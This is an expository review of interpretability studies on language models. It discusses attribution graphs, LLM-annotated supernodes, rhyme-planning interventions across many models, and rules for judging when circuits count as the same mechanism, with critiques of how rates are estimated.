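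The test supports the labels, but the 72.8% success rate doesn't measure how often the model uses two-step reasoning. A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of city, state and capital features worked, and the researchers tried stronger and weaker interventions when the default failed. Swapping the capital features alone could change the answer without involving the intermediate state. The same success criterion and search applied to the control groups, so the comparison with them is fair.

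The capitals experiment also shows one way to match roles. Birardi and Paulo specify in advance that every prompt has an input (the city), an intermediate concept (the state) and an answer (the capital), so "Texas" and "California" have the same role. This works well for a template, but ordinary text has no predefined list of roles.

### Annotating graphs with a language model

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which a language model reads short descriptions of the features in a graph and puts them into supernodes. The model, GPT-5 mini, first writes these descriptions in the usual way, using five texts per feature. The grouping then has three phases:

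1. The model reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, rarely adding a new group.
3. It merges equivalent groups, removes irrelevant ones, and moves features that are in the wrong place.

The method ignores token positions, layers and the edges of the graph. Each graph gets its own supernodes, but their names are in plain English, so researchers can compare graphs by comparing names. For example, a researcher who knows the right U.S. state for each prompt can look for "Texas" in one graph and "California" in another and count both as the intermediate step.

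Patel and colleagues did this for 100 prompts to Gemma-2-2B about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with another country. A program looked for the expected name among the supernodes, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand, such as failing to match "Portuguese" with "Portugal". The intermediate state or country had a supernode for 97 prompts. For two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features, but the language model hadn't grouped them. For the last, the pruned graph had no suitable features.

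The method therefore found the intermediate step in 97 of the 99 graphs that contained it (98%). In the remaining case, the step may be absent or may have been missed.

To check that the supernodes affected Gemma's answers, the researchers changed their activations. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. This happened both on prompts that Gemma had answered correctly and on prompts it had got wrong, so the model can use the intermediate step and still answer incorrectly.

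This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how common a named mechanism is, because it has a stated set of prompts, a result for each one and a causal check. But 97% is the share of graphs with the right supernode, not the share of prompts on which the answer depended on it. To measure that dependence, the researchers would have to choose a minimum change in probability and count the prompts that reached it. The set also includes each state once, so it gives Wyoming the same weight as California, which is unlikely to match what people ask.

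GPT-5 mini may produce false positives because it receives the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens while it groups the features. It could infer "Texas" from "Dallas" and "Austin" without using the features. However, its instructions are to take names only from the descriptions, and the causal check makes complete fabrication unlikely. A useful control would be to give it the Dallas prompt with features from another city's graph and measure how often it still outputs "Texas".

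The result also depends on the units in the graph. When Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with raw neurons, the language model put 21.6% of the neurons into supernodes, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a Vermont supernode.

The method did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier case studies had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 addition prompts, but only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the supernodes were named after digits or symbols in the prompt. Even if the 12 came from different graphs, a count based on names would find these mechanisms in at most about 6% of the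 prompts. Unless Gemma adds very differently from the models in those case studies, this rate is low almost entirely because of the labels.

The problem did not show up in the usual quality check, in which a language model is given a supernode's description and picks which of ten features belongs to it. The model was right 87% of the time on the arithmetic graphs, compared with 10% for random guessing. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it is informative about the mechanism. Before using the method to estimate a rate, researchers would need to test it on graphs where they already know the mechanism is present.

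### Two interesting graphs out of 1,000

Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept or competing answers. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to review by hand and judged two of them interesting.

One sentence began "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". The researchers interpret this as a sign of planning. The other sentence was about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best", and separate supernodes represented several possible award categories.

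The judge selected ten of the 1,000 graphs for being unusual, and nobody reviewed the other 990. A mechanism that appeared in hundreds of graphs might have seemed too ordinary to select. Even if planning occurred in only one of the ten reviewed graphs, it could have occurred in anywhere from 1 to 991 of the 1,000. The results therefore don't show that 0.2% of Wikipedia sentences involve interesting mechanisms, or that 0.1% involve planning.

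The 1,000 sentences were also not a random sample of Wikipedia, because Patel and colleagues kept a position only if Gemma's first choice was the true next word, its probability was at most 80%, and the word was not something like "the" or a punctuation mark. Only a few percent of the candidates passed. These filters suited the purpose of the search, which was to find sentences where the model is doing something worth examining. To estimate a rate from the same graphs, the researchers could first decide what counts as planning and then check for it in a random sample of the 1,000, though the rate would apply only to sentences that pass the filters.

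### Comparing the shape of graphs

Another way to avoid matching features is to compare only general properties of the graphs, such as how many nodes they have or how densely they are connected. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, use such properties to detect errors in a model's written reasoning. They build an attribution graph for each reasoning step written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and summarise it as a list of numbers, including the number of active features, the strength of their activations, the uncertainty of the output, and the length of the paths from input to output. A classifier then uses the list to predict whether the step is wrong.

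The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 50%. On arithmetic expressions, the classifier reached 92.5%, compared with 76.5% for the best method that didn't use graphs. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it reached 70.2%, compared with 62.6%.

The patterns transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions scored 57.0% on the word problems, and one trained on the word problems scored 55.1% on the expressions. Connections and paths mattered less than the activations and influence of individual nodes. On arithmetic, leaving out the connections and paths lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the information about individual nodes lowered it to 88.3%.

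Zhao and colleagues followed up one error in detail, in which the model was given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. They found a highly active feature associated with multiplication, and when they set it to zero, the model did the addition first and reached the right answer. This is good evidence about the cause of that error, but the classifier's success doesn't show how many other errors had the same cause, because graphs with similar summary numbers can contain entirely different mechanisms.

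In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions using retrieved documents. They merge all the features at each token into one node, so their graphs show how information moves between tokens but not which concepts are involved. For each of three sets of questions, they compare the graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on six measures, including the length of the longest path, the density of connections, and how much the flow depends on a single node.

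Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on one central node. Guo and colleagues interpret this as deeper reasoning, but longer paths could also come from longer answers or documents. Comparing examples of similar length would help separate these explanations.

### Why balanced samples distort rates

Sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers makes the two groups easy to compare, but it replaces the model's real error rate with 50%. To estimate the overall prevalence, researchers have to weight each group's rate by that group's real share of answers, as with the two name orders in the indirect-object prompts. If 80% of incorrect answers and 30% of correct ones have a shallow graph, a balanced sample would give 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%. Guo and colleagues' model answered 56.5% of a separate set of 667 questions correctly, and weighting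 by its 43.5% error rate on that set would give about 52%. For a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, the prevalence would be 32.5%.

The effect on a detector's false alarms can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues did not balance their samples, and only 1.2% of their arithmetic steps were wrong. When their classifier is set to catch 95% of the errors, it also flags 37.1% of the correct steps. The table applies these two rates to 10,000 steps of which 1.2% are wrong and to 10,000 steps from a balanced sample.

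| | 1.2% of steps wrong | 50% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 114 | 4,750 |
| Correct steps flagged | about 3,660 | about 1,850 |
| Share of all steps flagged | 38% | 66% |
| Share of flagged steps that are wrong | 3% | 72% |

The same classifier looks fairly reliable in the balanced sample, while in the other one 97% of its flags are false alarms.

Even the 1.2% error rate depends on which steps were filtered out. Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct, which they say probably removed more wrong steps than correct ones. They also dropped every step after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number should count as correct. Both choices give cleaner labels for training a classifier, but a researcher estimating the error rate in ordinary use would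 have to include the removed steps.

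## Intervening on every prompt: how often models plan a rhyme

Once a case study suggests a hypothesis about a mechanism, researchers can repeat one simple intervention on thousands of prompts and count the successes, without building or matching graphs. This can be cheap, and one of the teams below asked for about $600 on Manifund, a research-funding site, to cover the compute for steering a range of models.

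Rhyme is a good example because several teams have intervened on the same supposed mechanism, in which a model chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. One team calls such planning universal, while another finds that even large models seldom plan far ahead.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write this by improvising, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or by planning, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that ends with it.

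Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph backwards from "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. In another experiment, they suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green" from a different poem. The ending changed only when they did this at the newline.

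They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. (One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the criterion may have been looser than an exact match.)

The 70% is a success rate for plans that researchers insert. The closest figure for Haiku's own planning comes from counting active features. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They say that in the other half, the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or Haiku may not have planned. Haiku could therefore have planned in anywhere from about half to all of these poems.

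### The same couplet in a smaller model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B Instruct, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature as planning for a later word if it meets two criteria. First, the word must be among the tokens the feature most directly promotes. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the planned word from the output.

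Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met both criteria in the circuits they examined. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so they classify the couplet as improvised. This shows that not every model plans this couplet, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often Gemma plans a rhyme.

The criteria also test for a plan to say a particular word. Gemma's circuit for "habit" included features for sounds such as "et". A model that had planned a sound but not yet a word could fail this test and pass the ones described below.

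The team got closer to a rate with 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, so planning made up 54% of the classified tasks. They couldn't classify the other 36, in some cases because the supposedly planned token was already in the prompt and in others because the intervention turned the output into nonsense. Without an assumption about those 36 tasks, the share with planning could be anywhere from 22% (13/60) to 82% (49/60).

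### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a method that doesn't require a transcoder. They divide planning into two parts:

- **Forward planning:** the model represents some property of a later word at an earlier position.
- **Backward planning:** the model uses that representation to choose the words in between.

They took 10 rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from family A to family B, they calculated:

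v = 1.5 × (average activation on lines ending in B − average activation on lines ending in A)

They added v to the model's activation at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For each pair of families, they then had the model write 50 second lines for each of 20 test lines, and counted how many of the 1,000 couplets ended with a word in family B.

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, which had from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. A model that ordinarily rhymes only half the time can't be expected to produce a new rhyme every time it is steered, so the success rate of steering should be compared with the model's ordinary rhyming rate. Steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered models produced the natural one, except for the models that rhymed least often.

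To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. In one example, the model was given only "And stood for years, enduring every", where the missing word was "trick", which rhymed with "brick" in the deleted first line. If the model had built the second line towards that rhyme, it should fill in words from the same rhyme family more often than chance, measured as the average frequency of the other rhyme families in the same test.

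All 23 models scored above chance. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

Suppose the right rhyme family comes up 30% of the time and chance is 5%. If unplanned lines produce the right family at the chance rate and planned lines always produce it, the model planned (30 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 26%, of the lines. If planned lines produce it only 40% of the time, the model planned 25/35, or about 71%, of them. Beating chance therefore shows that some lines lead towards their rhyme, but it is compatible with a wide range of planning rates.

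Some of the excess over chance could also come from the topic. A first line ending in "night" will often lead to a second line about stars or darkness, which might end in "light" without any plan. The steered lines partly rule out this explanation, because their first lines come from a different family. But "night", "light" and "bright" have related meanings, so a vector averaged over lines ending in these words may carry some of that meaning as well as the sound.

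### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it does both. They generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had Qwen-3 models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose internals they studied, rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

For each model, they traced up to 100 successful couplets. The larger models show little sign of planning when they begin the second line. Shortly before the line ends, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which supplies the sound to rhyme with. Amplifying these features early in the second line made the rhyme arrive more than two words sooner. Suppressing them reduced the rhyming rate on these selected couplets from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model.

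The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen count these switches as forward planning.

The test for backward planning compared two versions of the second line, one written under steering and one without it. The steered model finished both versions after their last words were removed. If the steered line had been built towards the new rhyme, it should have led to that rhyme more often, but both versions led to it about equally often.

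They did find possible short-range plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they amplified such features as the model continued simple children's stories, it sometimes used the word in a fitting phrase. But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent and contained the word, with the preceding words adapted to fit it.

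### Is the rhyme stored at the newline?

Steering at the last word of the first line can't distinguish planning from improvisation. Even an improvising model needs the rhyme sound, which it can retrieve from the first line when it reaches the end of the second. Changing the sound stored there will change the rhyme whether the model uses it from the start of the second line or only at the end.

The newline is more informative, because if the rhyme is stored there, the model has at least carried it past the word that set it. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the newline with two other methods.

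They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the upcoming rhyme word from the model's activations. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the newline was clearly more accurate than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest accuracy gap between the two positions grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

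They then tested whether the models use this information. They paired first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one run into the other. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme after patches to every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
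| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching at the newline had a strong effect in only one of the 14 models tested, Gemma-3-27B. A probe could also decode the rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models, so a count based on probing would have included them. The probe may succeed only because the newline position attends to the preceding word and picks up its sound, even if no later computation uses that information.

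Each percentage comes from 100 completions, 20 for each of only five prompt pairs. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B at its best single layer, the average rate was 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, and rates ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Five pairs are enough to show that this model differs from the others, but too few to estimate precisely the rate for couplets in general.

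The patching test also scores only the final rhyme, so it can show where the model keeps information about the rhyme, but not whether the words in between lead up to it. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, which left the model less room to adapt the line.

Planning a specific word, such as "rabbit", is harder to explain as a memory of the first line, because the word doesn't appear there. Maar and colleagues steered the models at the newline towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. On the one prompt they report, this changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

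### A replication at a different position

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to replicate the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A table in the paper lists "steering success" as 70% for Haiku, 52% for Gemma and 78% for Llama. Haiku's figure is a success rate over 25 poems. The other two are the probabilities of a single injected word on favourable prompts, and the Gemma figure is the best result from 264 combinations of prompt and rhyme. The three figures therefore can't be used to compare how often steering works in each model.

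Jacopin's interventions also worked at a different position, the last token of the prompt, which came just before the rhyme word. An injection there can push the model directly towards the next word, so the effect is equally compatible with improvisation. Jacopin's July 2026 correction acknowledges the difference in position and reports that the newline has no causal effect in these models.

A later paper, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tests the newline directly in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When the models had a whole line to write, injecting a word at the newline made that word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. So the intervention was strong, but its effect didn't last to the end of the line.

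Jacopin chose the features for the words they promote rather than by tracing a plan, so they might also have been the wrong ones. A further test avoids this problem by replacing the model's entire activation at the newline, in every layer, with the activation from a poem that has a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

This is strong evidence that these small models don't carry the rhyme through the newline. Jacopin treats it as a limit on how far the Haiku result generalises, not as a refutation. Consistent with this reading, Ma and Rui found no strong newline effect in any model below 27 billion parameters.

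### Universal or rare?

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", while Hanna and Ameisen call planning several tokens ahead rare. These claims are mostly about different things. The first is that every model tested shows some planning, and the second is about how often, and how far ahead, a given model plans. If 23 models each planned 5% of their couplets, planning would be universal across models but rare across prompts.

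The two teams also agree about forward planning. Both can change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, including in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models they both tested. But under their definitions, a remembered sound counts as a forward plan. Almost any model that can rhyme with an earlier line meets these definitions, because it has to keep the sound somewhere.

They disagree about backward planning, which they test in different ways. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and the steering, then check whether the second line alone makes the rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen keep the steering on and check whether a line written under steering leads to the new rhyme more often than the original line does.

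The same couplet could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the model writes "Soaring above, bathed in golden" when steered towards "light", and "Soaring above where true joy will" without steering. If steering is then turned off, the model might continue the first text with a word in the "light" family 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so the first test would detect backward planning. If steering stays on, both rates might reach 40%, because the steering produces the rhyme regardless of the words before it, so the second test would not detect backward planning.

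The interventions also differ in quality. Maar and colleagues average over 85 lines per family and choose the layer and position where steering works best. Hanna and Ameisen select rhyme features with a rule that they say misses many of them, so traces of the old rhyme may remain and keep the model from adapting its line to the new one. This could explain part of their negative result, but their traced circuits, which involve no steering, also show the model retrieving the rhyme late.

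Maar and colleagues' circuit analysis identified two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. In four couplets, patching only these heads reproduced 59–93% of the effect of steering at a chosen point in the line. The heads usually made a significant contribution only towards the end of the line. Both teams' evidence therefore fits a model that starts the line fairly freely and prepares for the rhyme in the last few words. Whether this counts as planning depends on how many words ahead the definition requires a model to prepare.

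### Capacity and ordinary use

Several of these studies give a percentage that looks like a rate of planning. Each is a share of something else:

| Study | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | 70% | Injections across 25 poems that made Haiku end with the injected word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | about 40% | Steered couplets in which the larger Qwen-3 models used the new rhyme |
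| Ma and Rui | 67% | Completions from five prompt pairs in which Gemma-3-27B switched rhyme after a newline patch |

All three measure the model's capacity to use a rhyme or word that someone else has put in place. Prevalence is how often the model forms and follows a plan in ordinary use, when nobody intervenes.

Steering success is neither an upper nor a lower bound on prevalence. A model could follow every inserted plan but never make its own. Ma and Rui raise this possibility about their own result, where the newline in Gemma-3-27B might influence the rhyme only when someone patches it. A model could also plan every line but keep copies of the plan at several positions, so that changing one copy has little effect.

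Removing information from an otherwise normal run comes closer to measuring ordinary use. Maar and colleagues did this in Gemma3 27B by preventing later tokens from attending to the end of the first line. When later tokens could attend to neither the last word nor the newline, the model did poorly both at rhyming and at writing lines that lead to the right rhyme. With access to only one of them, it still did well, but its lines led to the right rhyme most often when it had access to both.

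So this model uses the newline at least a little in ordinary writing, but largely doesn't need it. The experiment also suggests that the words before the rhyme depend on information about the rhyme, as backward planning predicts. But the results are averages over the test set, so they don't show how many first lines this happens on.

### A test both teams could run

A common test would need the same first lines and models, and it would have to measure planning without inserting a rhyme. Pairs like Ma and Rui's make this possible, because "fright" and "fear" have similar meanings but different sounds:

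1. Draw first lines from a stated collection of poems, and make a second version of each by replacing its last word with a near-synonym that doesn't rhyme with it.
2. Let the model write many second lines for both versions, and keep all of them, including those that fail to rhyme.
3. Cut every second line halfway.
4. Place all the halves after the original first line, let the model finish them, and count how many end in a rhyme.

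If the model looks up the rhyme only near the end of a line, first halves written for "fear" should lead to a rhyme with "fright" as often as first halves written for "fright". If it plans the rhyme from the start, the halves written for "fright" should do so more often. Moving the cut closer to the end of the line would show how far ahead the planning begins.

Suppose, for one first line, 70% of the halves written for "fright" end in a rhyme and 50% of those written for "fear" do. With 50 samples of each, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 20 could easily be partly noise. With 500 samples of each, it falls to about 3 points, precise enough to classify individual first lines. The share of first lines with a gap above a threshold chosen in advance would then estimate how common backward planning is in that collection, provided suitable synonyms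 exist for a representative set of lines.

This test uses only the model's text, so it can't show which internal representation is responsible. Researchers could find out by patching the last word and the newline on the same first lines. Hanna and Ameisen's results predict little or no gap for Qwen-3 14B when the cut is halfway through the line. If Maar and colleagues are right about backward planning in the same model, a gap should appear at least when the cut comes a word or two before the rhyme.

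## When two prompts count as using the same mechanism

The rhyme studies disagreed partly because they defined a plan differently. Any estimate of how common a mechanism is also depends on the rule for recognising it on a new prompt. At least four rules are in use, and they can give very different rates on the same data.

### Four rules

- **Shared edges:** two prompts match if their circuits have enough connections in common. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
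- **Shared roles:** two prompts match if the model carries out the same steps, whichever components do the work. Recalling Texas on one prompt and California on another would count as the same step.
- **Transfer:** a prompt matches if a circuit found on other prompts is also faithful on this one.
- **Interchangeable representations:** two prompts match if researchers can copy an internal activation from one run into the other and the model uses the copied content correctly, as in the swap between Dallas and Oakland.

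A mechanism is a causal process described by what its steps do, so the shared-roles rule comes closest to this definition. The other three rules are easier to automate, but satisfying them is only evidence that the roles are the same.

### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues applied the transfer rule to 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, entity binding, addition and sequence completion. The two variants in a pair differ in one respect, such as the order of the names or the length of a list. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and measured how much worse it did on the other variant than that variant's own circuit:

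shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here C_i is the circuit found on variant i, D_j is the test set for variant j, and f is faithfulness. Transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. The researchers estimated this floor by resampling the 200 test prompts and measuring how much a circuit's score on its own variant changed. The median floor was 0.056.

In GPT-2 Small, for example, the circuit for prompts with names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on prompts with letters ("Person X"), compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On prompts with names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The shortfalls of 0.27 and 0.13 are both well above the floor of 0.04, so neither circuit transfers.

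Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs (32%), in one direction in 86 (63%), and in neither in 7 (5%). All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferred both ways, so a change in the prompt doesn't always require a different circuit.

The seven failures are the best evidence that a model can use several mechanisms within one task. Replacing names with letters caused a failure in both directions in all three models, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Other failures were marginal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the eighth item in a list scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the fourth item's own circuit. That shortfall of 0.059 narrowly exceeded the floor of 0.053. Only four of the seven pairs would still count as failures if the shortfall had to be at least 0.10 in both directions.

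The counts also depend on the number of test prompts. With 800 prompts instead of 200, the noise floors would be about half as high, and some pairs that now transfer would fail even though the models had not changed. A noise floor is suitable for testing whether there is any difference, but to estimate a rate, researchers would need a fixed tolerance that doesn't depend on the size of the test set.

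### What one-way transfer could mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for the 86 one-way pairs. One mechanism may include the other, as a procedure for adding three numbers might include everything needed to add two. Or the mechanisms may be distinct but overlap enough for one circuit to work on both variants.

ACC++ had placed the two name orders in GPT-2 Small in separate families, but their circuits transfer in one direction. The BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. The ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scored 0.85. The number of mechanisms a researcher counts would therefore depend on the starting circuit, with one mechanism if they started from the BABA circuit and two if they started from the ABBA circuit.

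A third explanation is that one of the circuits is poor. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for lists of three items scored 0.41 on such lists. The circuits for the six other list lengths scored from 0.82 to 1.55 on them, so all six transferred. The three-item circuit fell short on every other length by at least 0.26, which is above every noise floor in the study. This circuit therefore accounts for six of the 86 one-way pairs, and those six are weak evidence about how the model's mechanisms relate.

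### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes the strongest case against inferring separate mechanisms from separate circuits. In its main task, the model reads five random words followed by a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and has to predict the target next. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data. They ran ACDC on four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three samples of prompts each, in five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

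In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different frequency bands came from running the extraction again on new prompts. These circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, but two circuits from the same band averaged only 0.39. Across the five models, the gap between the two averages was 0.013 to 0.032.

Next, the researchers tested whether the edges found in only one band had an effect specific to that band. They started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the band they came from. A core of edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

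In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, so that core is not a set of edges that every circuit contains. We would expect this if the model has several interchangeable routes for the same information and ACDC keeps a different selection of them each time.

The researchers also copied activations between runs with words of different frequencies. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the run the activations came from in at least 94% of cases, and it made almost no difference whether the two runs used words from the same frequency band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the figures come from the layer where copying worked best, which was often close to the output, such as layer 11 of 12 or 23 of 24. By then the activation may already contain the answer, and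 copying it would transfer the answer no matter how the model had found it.

### Could these tests detect a real difference?

A negative result is convincing only if the test can also give a positive one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a single token at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule required the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, while the other required it to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table memorised in training.

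Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while removing MLPs did the reverse, so the two rules depended on different parts of the model. When the researchers ran their usual procedure on these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, and circuits for different rules had an average of 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The transfer test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. The control did not include copying activations between runs.

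The result also depends on keeping only the circuit's own edges during evaluation. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this source-level evaluation and finds that it raised the accuracy of the core common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, from about 12% to about 97% in the largest model. Testing transfer this way could make almost any circuit appear to work on almost any prompt.

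The study has several limits, most of them stated in the paper. It covers one family of models and one kind of variation. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer, but it didn't include activation copying. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so the test could miss two frequency bands using the same edge at different positions. The study also didn't look for different features inside a component. The two-rule control used tiny models built for the purpose, and real mechanisms may be harder to separate.

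Transfer was not fully symmetric either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this gap would probably count as one-way transfer. The researchers instead attribute the gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. That explanation doesn't apply to Rai and colleagues' pairs, because all their circuits for a given model had the same number of edges.

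Both studies can be right, because changing how common the words are doesn't change the prompt's structure, while replacing names with letters or asking about a different position may require other steps. The studies suggest that a low Jaccard index is poor evidence of separate mechanisms and that failed transfer in both directions is better evidence. Results on addition in Llama-3.1-8B support this, since the circuits for sums written in symbols and in words are nearly interchangeable but had a Jaccard index of only 0.35.

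Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that no task has a single canonical circuit. They searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that could identify the indirect object with all other edges set to zero, and penalised overlap with subgraphs they had already found. Two of the subgraphs they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every test prompt but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04.

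This shows that different parts of a model can each do the task alone, but not that the intact model uses both. Removing the first subgraph leaves 93% of the second in place, along with the rest of the model, but accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Either the few shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes. In both cases, the second subgraph does not keep working when the first is removed.

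### Components, neurons and features

Overlap also depends on the units that make up the circuit, as in the trade-off that Li and Subramani found between whole components and neurons. They traced circuits for 1,000 prompts per task in five models, on six tasks that included addition and science questions. They measured two properties:

- **Consistency:** the average share of a prompt's circuit made up of units that appear in at least half of the circuits for that task.
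- **Specificity:** the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit.

| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up more than 90% of the units in the component circuits, and they may do general work that every task needs. Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features only in Gemma-2-2B, where the features behaved much like neurons, so using these better units did not solve the problem.

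For most tasks, removing the components that were in that task's circuit but not in the circuit of the task it was compared with hurt performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. Addition was a partial exception, since removing such components from its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

Circuit overlap can depend more on the attribution method than on the task. Circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the component level, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A threshold for "same mechanism" therefore means little unless researchers also report how much circuits overlap when they repeat the extraction with the same method and units.

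### When similarity has no natural boundary

Estimating a rate requires sorting prompts into classes, but the similarity between their circuits may change gradually. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of eight objects in eight boxes and found a separate circuit for questions about each position in the list. Circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, and the index fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. For comparison, circuits found on two halves of the prompts for the same variant had an index of 0.58, and two random sets of edges had an index of 0.026.

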